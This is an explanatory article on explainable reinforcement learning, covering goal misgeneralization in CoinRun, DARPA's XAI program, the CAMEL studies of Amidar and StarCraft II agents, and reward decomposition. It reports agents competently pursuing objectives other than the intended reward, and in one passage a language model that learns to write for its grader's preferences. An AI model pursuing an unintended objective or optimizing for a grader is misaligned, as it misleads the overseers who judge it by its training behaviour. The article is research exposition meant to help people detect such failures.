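# Explainable reinforcement learning and what it reveals about an agent's objective

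## Agents, rewards and the objective a trained agent pursues

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a trained agent acts as it does. An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another, such as a program that plays a video game, steers a car or moves a robot arm. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a numerical signal, the training reward, instead of showing the agent the right action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent by trial and error until its actions collect a lot of that reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network with millions of parameters, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about what the agent will do next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the growth of interest in the field to the Explainable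 AI project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

People ask why a trained agent took a particular action, how it behaves in general, and which experiences shaped it. It is harder to find out what the agent is trying to bring about, because two agents with different aims can behave identically in every situation their designers thought to test and behave differently only later.

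### Rewards, values and policies

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, with a coin on D. It can step left or right, and a step left from A leaves it on A. Entering D collects the coin, gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The state is the square the agent is on, the actions are left and right, and the policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. Many policies are partly random and give each action a probability.

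A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the coin is worth 10 to an agent on C about to step onto D, 9 to an agent on B and 8.1 to an agent on A. The choice of γ matters a good deal in long games, where a coin 200 steps away keeps about 82% of its value at γ = 0.999 but almost none at γ = 0.9.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition for a policy π:

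Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′)

The value of action a in state s is the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of what comes next, averaged over the states s′ that may follow and the actions a′ that the policy may then choose. Under the policy that always steps right, "right" has a Q-value of 9 on square B. "Left" moves the agent to A, where the coin is worth 8.1, and one more step of discounting reduces that to 7.29. The detour therefore lowers the value by 1.71.

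Agents use such numbers in different ways. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms, trains a policy network directly. In the common "actor-critic" arrangement, the policy network is the actor, and a critic estimates how much reward to expect from each state. During training, the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to assess whether an action turned out better than expected. After training, the actor selects actions without using the critic. An explanation based on the critic's estimates therefore describes a part of the system that does not select the actions.

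"The agent's goal" can mean three things. It can mean the training reward, which the designers wrote down. It can mean the reward that the agent's value estimates predict, which depends on what the critic or Q-network has learned. Or it can mean the operative objective, which is what the agent's choices are organized to bring about in both new and familiar situations. Some agents, such as one that has only memorized a sequence of moves, have no operative objective.

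In the corridor these meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose another designer gives a reward of 10 for reaching square D, whether or not the coin is there. As long as the coin stays on D, the Q-values and the best policy are the same as before. If someone moves the coin to A and starts the agent on B, the best move depends on which reward is used.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles stand between them. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

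Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could still reach. The agents could still get past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they did get the coin, they had usually bumped into it on the way.

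Those accidents make the raw success rate misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the ordinary levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference may simply reflect the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

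In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. They also made the coin invisible, which would have reduced the reward of an agent that steered by the coin, but the agent's average reward hardly changed.

Small changes in training altered the outcome. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and as that share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often. Shah and colleagues instead scattered the coin over the last fifth of each level during training, and the resulting agent went for the coin wherever it lay. Their footage, *coinrun videos*, shows both agents dodging monsters competently, but one takes the coin while the other waits at the end of the level until time runs out.

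Researchers now call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training reward was meant to teach. In another of their examples, Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of its surroundings upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Because their definition requires competence, they count this as a loss of capability and attribute no new goal to the agent. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or have a "desire" for it, only to behave in a way that amounts to doing some task well.

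A later version of the CoinRun paper, from 2022, includes a calculation for distinguishing an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. Koch and colleagues scripted paths through a small grid and compared the hypothesis that an agent heading for some square had produced each path with the hypothesis that a "device" had, reacting by fixed rule to the kind of cell in front of it. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the wrong square and 0.0674 for a policy that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The method needs a list of candidate goals with a probability for each, and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so for CoinRun itself researchers infer the agent's goal by watching it.

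In the same version of the paper, Koch and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to the moments just before the agent crossed, so an agent acting on the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

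The three meanings of "goal" therefore give different answers for this agent: the designers rewarded the coin, the critic predicts reward at the wall, and the actor moves right. Saying that the agent "wants to reach the end of the level" is a simplification, though it works well enough in levels with solid walls.

### How often must training tell the goals apart?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a handful of unusual training levels does not always cure the problem, although 2% seemed to be enough in CoinRun. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one, as in an ordinary CoinRun level. A level is "distinguishing" if at least one such policy is not optimal for the intended goal.

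Distinguishing levels may not help if they are rare. If the reward is scaled so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the unintended goal perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of training made up of distinguishing levels. Real training stops near the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the misdirected policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the network and the algorithm tend to produce.

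Their experiments measured this threshold with a simulated mouse in mazes. In one game the cheese usually lay in a corner, and in another the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Standard training produced misdirected agents in both until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training scheme that seeks out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corner game, every variant of the scheme produced the intended behavior when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The scheme was less dependable with keys and chests, where one variant did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. The scheme also relies on designers to generate distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly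 in them, which is difficult when they do not know what the unintended goal might be.

Agents can fail to use information that is present throughout training. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Apples earned the agents reward, but shields never did. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

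Agents can still show consistent preferences in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, some with a second round of training on a different object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training had not required consistent preferences. Values learned in the first round persisted after the second, so the latest training reward does not fully predict which objects such an agent will pursue.

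Shape guided these agents more strongly than color. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to fetch a yellow gem, which nearly always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Both teams used PPO with convolutional networks, the standard type for images. This suggests that the feature an agent learns to pursue can depend on details of the set-up that researchers would not think to report as design decisions.

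### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of classifying methods for explaining agents. Two older distinctions remain useful. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a jump at a particular moment in CoinRun, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. A post-hoc explanation is computed from a finished agent, while an intrinsic explanation depends on how the designers built or trained the agent, for example by making its policy a decision tree small enough to read. An explanation can be classified by both distinctions, so a readable tree that imitates a finished neural network is both global and post-hoc.

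Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) merges that scheme with those of two other surveys, including a later edition of the one by Milani and colleagues, and counts the papers in each category.

| What the method explains | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
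| Action | Why did it do this, at this moment? | 105 |
| Learning | How did the policy come to be as it is? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which moments in this episode decided the outcome? | 11 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimizing? | 3 |

By this count, fewer than 1% of the papers set out to explain the agent's objective. The figure somewhat understates the attention to objectives because the categories overlap. Reward decomposition, for example, splits an agent's Q-values into named types of reward. Rachum and colleagues put it under actions and Milani and colleagues put it under learning, but Saulières says its purpose is to find out which goal the agent is trying to achieve. CoinRun suggests a way to test whether reward decomposition and related methods can do that.

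### The two-agent test

Of two agents that play CoinRun well, one might seek the coin while the other seeks the end of the level. Would an explanation method produce different output for the two agents if it were applied only in ordinary levels, where the coin lies at the end?

Shah and colleagues trained something very close to such a pair. They fixed the coin at the end of the level for one agent and varied its position within the last fifth of the level for the other.

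The restriction to ordinary levels matters because an explanation would be most valuable if it identified the end wall before anyone had thought of moving the coin. Moving the coin would show at once which of the two the agent pursues, but a person who knows to move it can simply watch the agent and has little need of an explanation. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of the features that happened to coincide in training. A method that fails to identify the end wall may still be useful for suggesting which experiments to run.

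If the two policies give the same probabilities to the same actions in every ordinary state, any explanation method that uses only those choices, whether local or global, must return the same output for both agents. The same problem arises in mathematical work on inferring a reward from observed behavior. Methods that use the network's internals have more information, because Q-values or sensitivities to parts of the image can differ even where actions agree. But they don't always differ. In the corridor example, rewarding the coin and rewarding square D gave identical Q-values.

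To pass, a method must produce outputs that differ in a way a person could trace to the objective, using only the ordinary levels. A difference alone is not enough, because two networks trained on the same reward from different random starting points will also differ internally.

The same difficulty arises with language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) considers a model that learns that its grader prefers one style of computer code and then starts writing in that style. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user also likes the style and be trying to serve the user. To distinguish the two, the researchers train the model to believe that the grader and the user want opposite things, then see which belief its behavior follows. Like moving the coin, this separates two objectives that had predicted the same behavior,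 and it was possible because the researchers already had both objectives in mind.

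## What DARPA's program asked for and delivered on autonomous agents

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from May 2017 to 2021. Its manager, David Gunning, had briefed prospective bidders in summer 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) wrote that the program was meant to help end users who depend on an AI system's decisions and have to judge when it will succeed, when it will fail and how to correct it. DARPA wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, so an explanation that leads someone to distrust a bad system counts as a success.

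Bidders could choose between two challenge areas. In data analytics, an analyst receives recommendations from a classifier and decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a reinforcement learning agent, such as a simulated drone, carries out missions. An operator later reviews an explanation of what the agent did and decides which future tasks to delegate to it. The agent's objective matters a great deal to that decision because the operator has seen only past missions.

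*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 teams that were building explainable systems. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. For the first 18 months, the teams tested their systems on problems they chose themselves. DARPA had planned to move them to common problems for the remaining 30 months, but it decided that a wide range of problems would be more valuable. The six teams working on autonomy therefore had no shared agent on which to compare their methods.

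### What counted as a good explanation

Gunning's briefing proposed five groups of measures. Users would rate how clear and useful an explanation was. Evaluators would test the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, and check whether explanations improved the user's performance and whether the user trusted the system at the right times. The fifth group, finding and correcting the system's errors, counted as "extra credit".

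Two of the mental-model measures directly concern behavior, asking users to predict what the system will do and how to intervene. Gunning and Aha's later version includes the ability to predict the system's decisions "in new situations". This comes closest to testing whether the user knows the agent's objective. In CoinRun, however, such a test would reveal a user's mistaken idea of the goal only if the evaluator thought to move the coin.

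None of the measures tested whether a user could discover that an agent was pursuing a goal its designers had not intended. "Identifying errors" does not cover this, because an agent with an unintended goal can still collect the coin in every tested level and so make no errors.

The psychology team worked out how to run these tests. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommended asking users to predict the system's output in test cases, state their confidence and justify each prediction. They added that researchers need a clear rationale for choosing the cases. They also advised using more than one test of understanding, because people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and operators in an earlier study had controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. High satisfaction or a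 good score is therefore weak evidence that a user knows what an agent is pursuing.

Hoffman and colleagues also listed ten questions that lead people to seek explanations. One was "What does it achieve?", but they linked it to understanding the system's "functions and uses". A user could answer it correctly by saying what the designers built the system to do.

### Six approaches to autonomy

The autonomy teams tried to explain different things and used different methods. The table draws on Gunning and Aha's account of the teams' plans and early demonstrations.

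| Team | What it set out to explain | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Individual decisions, using additional networks or models with a readable structure | Simulated driving, StarCraft II |
| Charles River Analytics | The conditions that cause an agent to choose an action | Atari games, StarCraft II |
| UCLA | How a system interprets a scene, what other actions would lead to, and the utility behind its choices | Simulated robots, a driving game |
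| Oregon State | Learned choices inside partly hand-written programs, with labels for types of reward | Strategy games |
| PARC | A drone's knowledge, competence and plans | Simulated drone missions |
| Carnegie Mellon | How a policy behaves and which training data influenced it most | Atari games, simulated driving, service robots |

Reward decomposition starts from Oregon State's labels for types of reward. The team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) thought an explanation should convey what information a system uses, whether it understands how things work, and what its goals are.

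PARC's finished system, COGLE, did less than that. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. For each mission, a user had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better. "What" explanations compared the drones' actions, "Why" explanations attributed the differences to the drones' competencies, and "Where" explanations marked risks on a map. The team determined the competencies by changing the conditions and observing how the drones coped.

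These explanations describe how well a drone can carry out a mission that somebody else specified, but they do not identify any other objective it might be pursuing at the same time. Even for judging competence, explanations given after each decision had only a small effect on users' ability to pick the better drone by themselves. Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before the user decides.

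### The Amidar agent

The team led by Charles River Analytics gave the fullest account of what can go wrong. Its project, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, and its partners included the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University.

The team began with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, which they chose after spending a week playing 1980s video games (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). The player earns points for walking along each line of the board for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The team trained a Deep Q-Network until it consistently finished all or most of the first level.

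The agent looked clever because it would move toward an enemy and turn onto a side street at the last possible moment. The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under different conditions. An explanation might be that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going straight if the enemy had not been there.

The software produced no sensible explanations of this kind. The agent reacted inconsistently when the researchers changed the situation, and after a lot of debugging they began to suspect the agent instead of their software. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player, and the agent's score fell sharply each time.

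Witty, Lee and colleagues had investigated this weakness in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a version of Amidar that they could alter one feature at a time. In one example, they filled in one line segment before the game began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. When they filled in up to four of the board's 88 segments, or moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the game without completing any segments.

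Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each kind of altered board to check whether the boards were simply harder. Agents trained with some segments already filled reached 77% of the original agent's normal score, and those trained with random starting positions reached 90%, so both kinds of board were quite playable. The result for removing enemies is harder to interpret, because even an agent trained that way reached only 14%.

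The original agent had done more than memorize one sequence of moves. It coped better when it took over from a human player, or after 10 or 20 random moves, than on the altered boards. But the standard game did little to make it learn general rules, since the player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the resulting agent did better in every condition and earned almost twice as much reward on the altered boards.

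The agent's Q-values were also misleading. On the normal board, their errors were small and roughly balanced around zero, but in unfamiliar states the agent always overestimated future reward. A Deep Q-Network chooses its actions using these values, so an explanation that displayed them would have described the agent's decisions accurately. It would also have shown a good expected score for an agent that was about to stand still until an enemy caught it.

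Druce and colleagues considered the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They concluded that it had memorized good choices for some states without learning a general rule for assessing choices in others. They compared it to an actor who leaves the room because that is in the script and cannot say what would happen in a different scene.

That goes a little too far, because "It learned this action for this state" is a useful explanation that corrects the impression that the agent was evading enemies. The team could not find a purpose behind the actions that held up when the board changed. The agent lost its competence as well as its score, so its failure does not count as goal misgeneralization. The explanation software contributed to the discovery only by failing, and experiments on the game were needed to show that the problem was in the agent.

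The team then tested other algorithms and games, and found that all the algorithms could overfit to their training conditions. After training on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, PPO coped with 90% of new variants and a Deep Q-Network with 80%. These figures measure competence, not whether the agents sought the coin or the wall.

### Telling users when to trust the agent

The Amidar result led the team to consider a more modest kind of explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) built an interface that showed how far the agent's value estimates were from the rewards it collected. It also showed how far the current state was from any state seen in training, measured by the distance between the network's internal representations. Another panel showed whether the agent would still earn at least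 about 75% of its usual reward if someone added a line, filled one in or moved the player.

Eighteen people took part in the study, some with this interface and some with only the game. Acceptance of the system averaged 4.02 out of 5 with explanations and 2.67 without. Trust averaged 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), although the paper's abstract presents it as significant. Participants with explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform.

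Higher trust is also an odd aim for agents this brittle. DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, but most of the questionnaire measured how favorably people viewed the agent or the interface. One item did ask participants how far they agreed that they understood the player's "goals, actions and output", but it didn't test whether they had the goals right.

### How the causal model worked

The team later moved to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies. The network's inputs there are too detailed to serve as an explanation, because users want to know things like the number of enemies or the health of a unit. Changing raw inputs can also suggest false conclusions about these things. Members of the same team raised this objection against saliency maps.

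CAMEL therefore used a separate causal model to predict the agent's action from variables that a person would recognize, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. To gather training data, the researchers changed one aspect of the environment while holding the others constant, and recorded how the agent responded. The model could then estimate what the agent would have done under conditions that had not occurred. The explanation system queried it repeatedly to find changes that would have led to a different action. In the company's example, a user asks why the agent attacked and learns that it would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher.

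Many changes can alter a decision, and the system has to choose which to present. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a philosopher's example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure seems to explain why they died. The team found no general way to automate that judgment.

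A causal model of this kind could have helped with CoinRun. Anyone listing the game's natural variables would include the coin, and a routine experiment that removed it would show that the agent keeps running without it, even if nobody had suspected a problem. But the experiment goes outside the game's ordinary levels, so the method does not pass the two-agent test. Also, if the list of variables omits the feature that the agent actually follows, the model cannot attribute the agent's actions to that feature.

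Other researchers use causal models to trace an action to its likely consequences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) models how actions affect variables in the environment and includes a study of 120 people watching StarCraft II agents. The causal structure would be the same for both CoinRun agents, because they play the same game and moving right brings each of them closer to both the coin and the wall.

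In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts in strategy games examined causal graphs of an agent's overall strategy and individual decisions. Their average ratings were mostly above 4 ("somewhat agree"), and one expert felt more confident about predicting the agent's next moves. However, the feedback loops in the graphs were not always easy to interpret. Hoffman and colleagues warned about overconfidence, so such ratings need to be checked against actual predictions.

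### Planted failures in StarCraft II

The Charles River team's final study did give people a reason to learn how the agent behaved. Participants played a StarCraft II scenario in which they defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three alien roaches. They could command both groups themselves or hand one to an AI helper. They earned 20 points for each surviving marine and up to 100 more for the condition of a supply depot. Most had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and none needed a background in AI.

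The researchers had deliberately made the helper perform poorly in about a third of the waves. When it recognized certain conditions, such as an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map together with an odd number of marines, it stopped attacking and only moved toward the enemy. Participants could benefit from the helper only if they learned when to use it.

The team measured participants' performance and understanding when they played alone, with the helper before explanations, and with the helper after explanations. The interface replayed earlier games and let participants select any of the helper's actions to see which conditions led to it. An experimenter took participants through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on their meaning, so the study tested the explanations together with extensive teaching.

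Participants' understanding and performance improved after the explanations, and the team found no significant improvement without them. Participants became better at choosing when to use the helper. Some also learned to prevent its failures, for example by positioning their marines to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating because participants used what they learned to change the outcome.

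Participants also held firm and mistaken ideas about the helper. Several dismissed it as terrible after a few failures. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Others attributed feelings to the helper, saying it was "scared of the big enemies" or overwhelmed. Druce and colleagues report that participants explained even simple behavior, such as attacking the nearest enemy, with elaborate accounts of goals, beliefs and tactics. One participant was sure that the helper would "go for the biggest guy".

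That participant had inferred an objective from the agent's behavior and probably got it wrong. When the nearest enemy is also the biggest, the two rules produce the same action, so watching more such moments would only have strengthened the mistake. The researchers had made a similar mistake with Amidar, at first taking the agent's moves for deliberate dodging, even though they had access to the network and far more experience with AI. Examples that contrasted good and bad behavior, with consistent explanations of each, helped correct participants' ideas.

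Participants who discovered a planted failure learned a rule linking a condition to an action, but not what the helper was trying to achieve. The rule let them predict the next failure on this map, which is what DARPA's measures required. Knowing the helper's objective would help them predict its behavior in situations the rule does not cover. They could not use the rule about odd numbers of marines to predict what the helper would do on a new map or with different units, and the failure served no other goal that they could have discovered.

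The conditions were also unusually easy for the method to find. The researchers had defined them by the position, health and number of units, and the explanations used the same kinds of variables. The failures occurred repeatedly during the study, so the causal model could learn from examples of them.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a task that looks more like the two-agent test. Non-experts used counterfactual explanations to decide which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed, whereas both agents in the two-agent test play well.

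### What became of the methods

The program's managers and its lead evaluator published an assessment in 2021. Researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants, guiding about 1,900 of them through the experiments and leaving the rest to work alone. The managers found no universal solution because different users need different explanations, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis to a colleague or to a patient. The psychology team had described how explanation works, but building a computational model of it had proved too ambitious. The managers also thought that measuring how well an explanation works still needed much more work.

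Some teams in DARPA's program found that training a system to produce explanations could improve its performance. This was a better result than DARPA had expected, because it had assumed that the most capable systems would be the hardest to explain.

The program also left a public collection of software, papers and data called the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK, with separate sections for analytics and autonomy. Kitware, a software company that had taken part in the program, built the first version in a one-year follow-on project. Later work on the toolkit has concentrated on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) lists five methods, four for images and one for reinforcement learning, and demonstrates the reinforcement learning method on an agent that plays the Atari game Breakout.

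Hu and colleagues also describe an image-recognition version of the two-agent problem, in which two models detect aircraft equally well in test images, but one relies on wings and engines and the other on the aircraft's shadow. They suggest that saliency maps could expose the difference. Their experiment, however, compared two ordinary detectors on drone footage. The maps showed that one focused on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other on their torsos, but neither detector was known to rely on a misleading feature, so the experiment did not test whether the maps could expose one.

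The toolkit reached military testing through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office that develops software for testing AI across the Department of Defense. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract for a second phase. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), the toolkit's focus there was computer vision, including image classification and object detection. The company still described moving the tools into operational use as a goal. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists DARPA's program and its aims but no test that used its methods.

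Work on explaining reinforcement learning agents has continued mainly as research. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman et al., 2023) introduced an open-source toolkit for finding weaknesses in trained agents before deployment. The toolkit comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Charles River Analytics brought its causal models to a project called RELAX, which aims to help the Air Force understand the recommendations of AI mission-planning systems. The team is compiling an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators understand, so that it can relate the system's internal data to those concepts.

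## Reward decomposition

Most training rewards are sums of several parts. The designer of a racing game might give points for progress and deduct points for crashes, but the learning algorithm normally receives only the total. When the trained car swerves, its Q-value for swerving is higher than its Q-value for driving straight on, but these values don't show whether the difference comes from faster expected progress or from avoiding a crash.

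Reward decomposition keeps the parts of a reward separate, so that the agent learns a Q-value for each one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version of the method. As an example of a reward worth splitting, it cites the one OpenAI used to train an agent to play the strategy game Dota 2, which summed more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths.

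### A Q-value for each type of reward

The designer first lists the types of reward, C, and writes the training reward as a sum over them:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

For each type c, the agent learns a separate Q-value, Q_c(s, a), which predicts only the future reward of that type. Expected values add up, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

For each action, the agent learns a separate value for each type of reward, and it takes the action with the highest total. To explain the choice, the software draws a bar for each type of reward under each action. The explanation is intrinsic because the agent learns the separate values during training, and it is local because it covers one decision at a time.

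In the four-square corridor with the coin on D, suppose that the agent also loses 1 point per step. The designer calls the two reward types "coin" and "time". On square B, with γ = 0.9, "right" has a coin value of 9 and a time value of −1.9. "Left" has a coin value of 7.29 and a time value of −3.44, because the detour takes four steps instead of two. The agent steps right, and the bars show that this gains it 1.71 on the coin and 1.54 on time over stepping left.

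Researchers were adding up separate Q-values before they used them for explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler sub-agents, each with its own reward. A central arbitrator added up the sub-agents' Q-values and chose the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars wanted to simplify the design of complex agents, and later researchers used similar schemes to speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that some of these schemes produce bars that don't accurately show what the agent will do.

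### Three ways to learn the values

All three algorithms that they compared learn in small steps. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each type and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q_c(s, a) a little toward

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

The algorithms differ only in the next action, a′, that they plug into this formula.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ | What Q_c comes to estimate |
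|---|---|---|
| HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) | The best action for type c alone | Reward of type c if the agent pursued nothing else from then on |
| drSARSA (decomposed reward SARSA) | The action the agent takes next in training, sometimes at random | Reward of type c while the agent is still exploring |
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest total over all types | Reward of type c under the agent's own best policy |

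HRA can add together rewards that the agent can't both collect. Suppose an agent can end the game now for 20 points or step to a fork with two exits that each end the game, one for 10 points of gold and the other for 15 points of treasure. HRA values the step to the fork at 9 for gold and 13.5 for treasure, a total of 22.5, so the agent turns down the 20 points. But the agent can take only one exit, so the step is worth 13.5. Russell and Zimdars had already observed that learning each part in isolation leads to poor behavior overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues add that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, however long the training lasts.

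With drSARSA the agent learns to act well, but the bars describe its behavior during training. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff and picks one of four directions at random 10% of the time, so that 2.5% of its moves beside the edge take it over. If a fall loses the agent 10 points, each of those moves carries an expected loss of 0.25. Designers usually switch off the random moves after training, and the agent stops falling, but its "cliff" bar still includes the loss. Exploring less would not solve the problem, because the bars also have to be accurate for actions the agent does not prefer, and it learns about those by trying them.

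drQ avoids both faults by finding the best action for the total and then updating every part as if the agent will take that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, for every type, state and action, Q_c(s, a) converges with probability 1 to the correct value under the optimal policy. The theorem needs the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the sizes α of the learning steps must satisfy Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞. Older proofs already covered the total. They rely on each update shrinking the distance to the right answer, a property that the separate parts lack early in training. The new proof establishes that the parts acquire it after a finite number of updates.

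The theorem applies to agents that store a separate number for every state and action in a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues also built a neural-network version, drDQN, but the proof doesn't cover it. A table can't generalize from one state to another, so the question of whether the agent follows the coin or the wall hardly arises. The guarantee concerns how accurately the bars predict reward in the agent's training environment.

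### From bars to reasons

People usually want to know why the agent preferred one action to another. The reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts the bars of the rejected action from the bars of the preferred one:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for the choice, and a negative one is a reason against it. A full list of these reasons can overwhelm the reader when there are ten or more types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the critical reasons on each side.

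Suppose a delivery robot takes a ramp instead of the stairs. The differences are +6 for safety, +4 for energy, −5 for time and −3 for noise, so the ramp wins by 2 points overall. The computation has four steps:

1. Add up the reasons against the ramp. The total disadvantage is 5 + 3 = 8.
2. Find the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs it. Safety alone gives 6, which is too little, but safety and energy together give 10. Both are critical.
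3. Drop the smallest critical reason, energy. The remaining 6 is the "just-insufficient advantage", which fails to justify the choice.
4. Find the smallest set of negative reasons that adds up to more than 6. Time alone gives 5, so the set needs noise as well.

The last two steps show that the explanation has to mention energy because, without it, the drawbacks in time and noise would outweigh the gain in safety. The MSX keeps all four reasons in this example, but if the ramp also had a 1-point advantage in motor wear, the MSX would leave that out. If the ramp were better in every respect, both sets would be empty.

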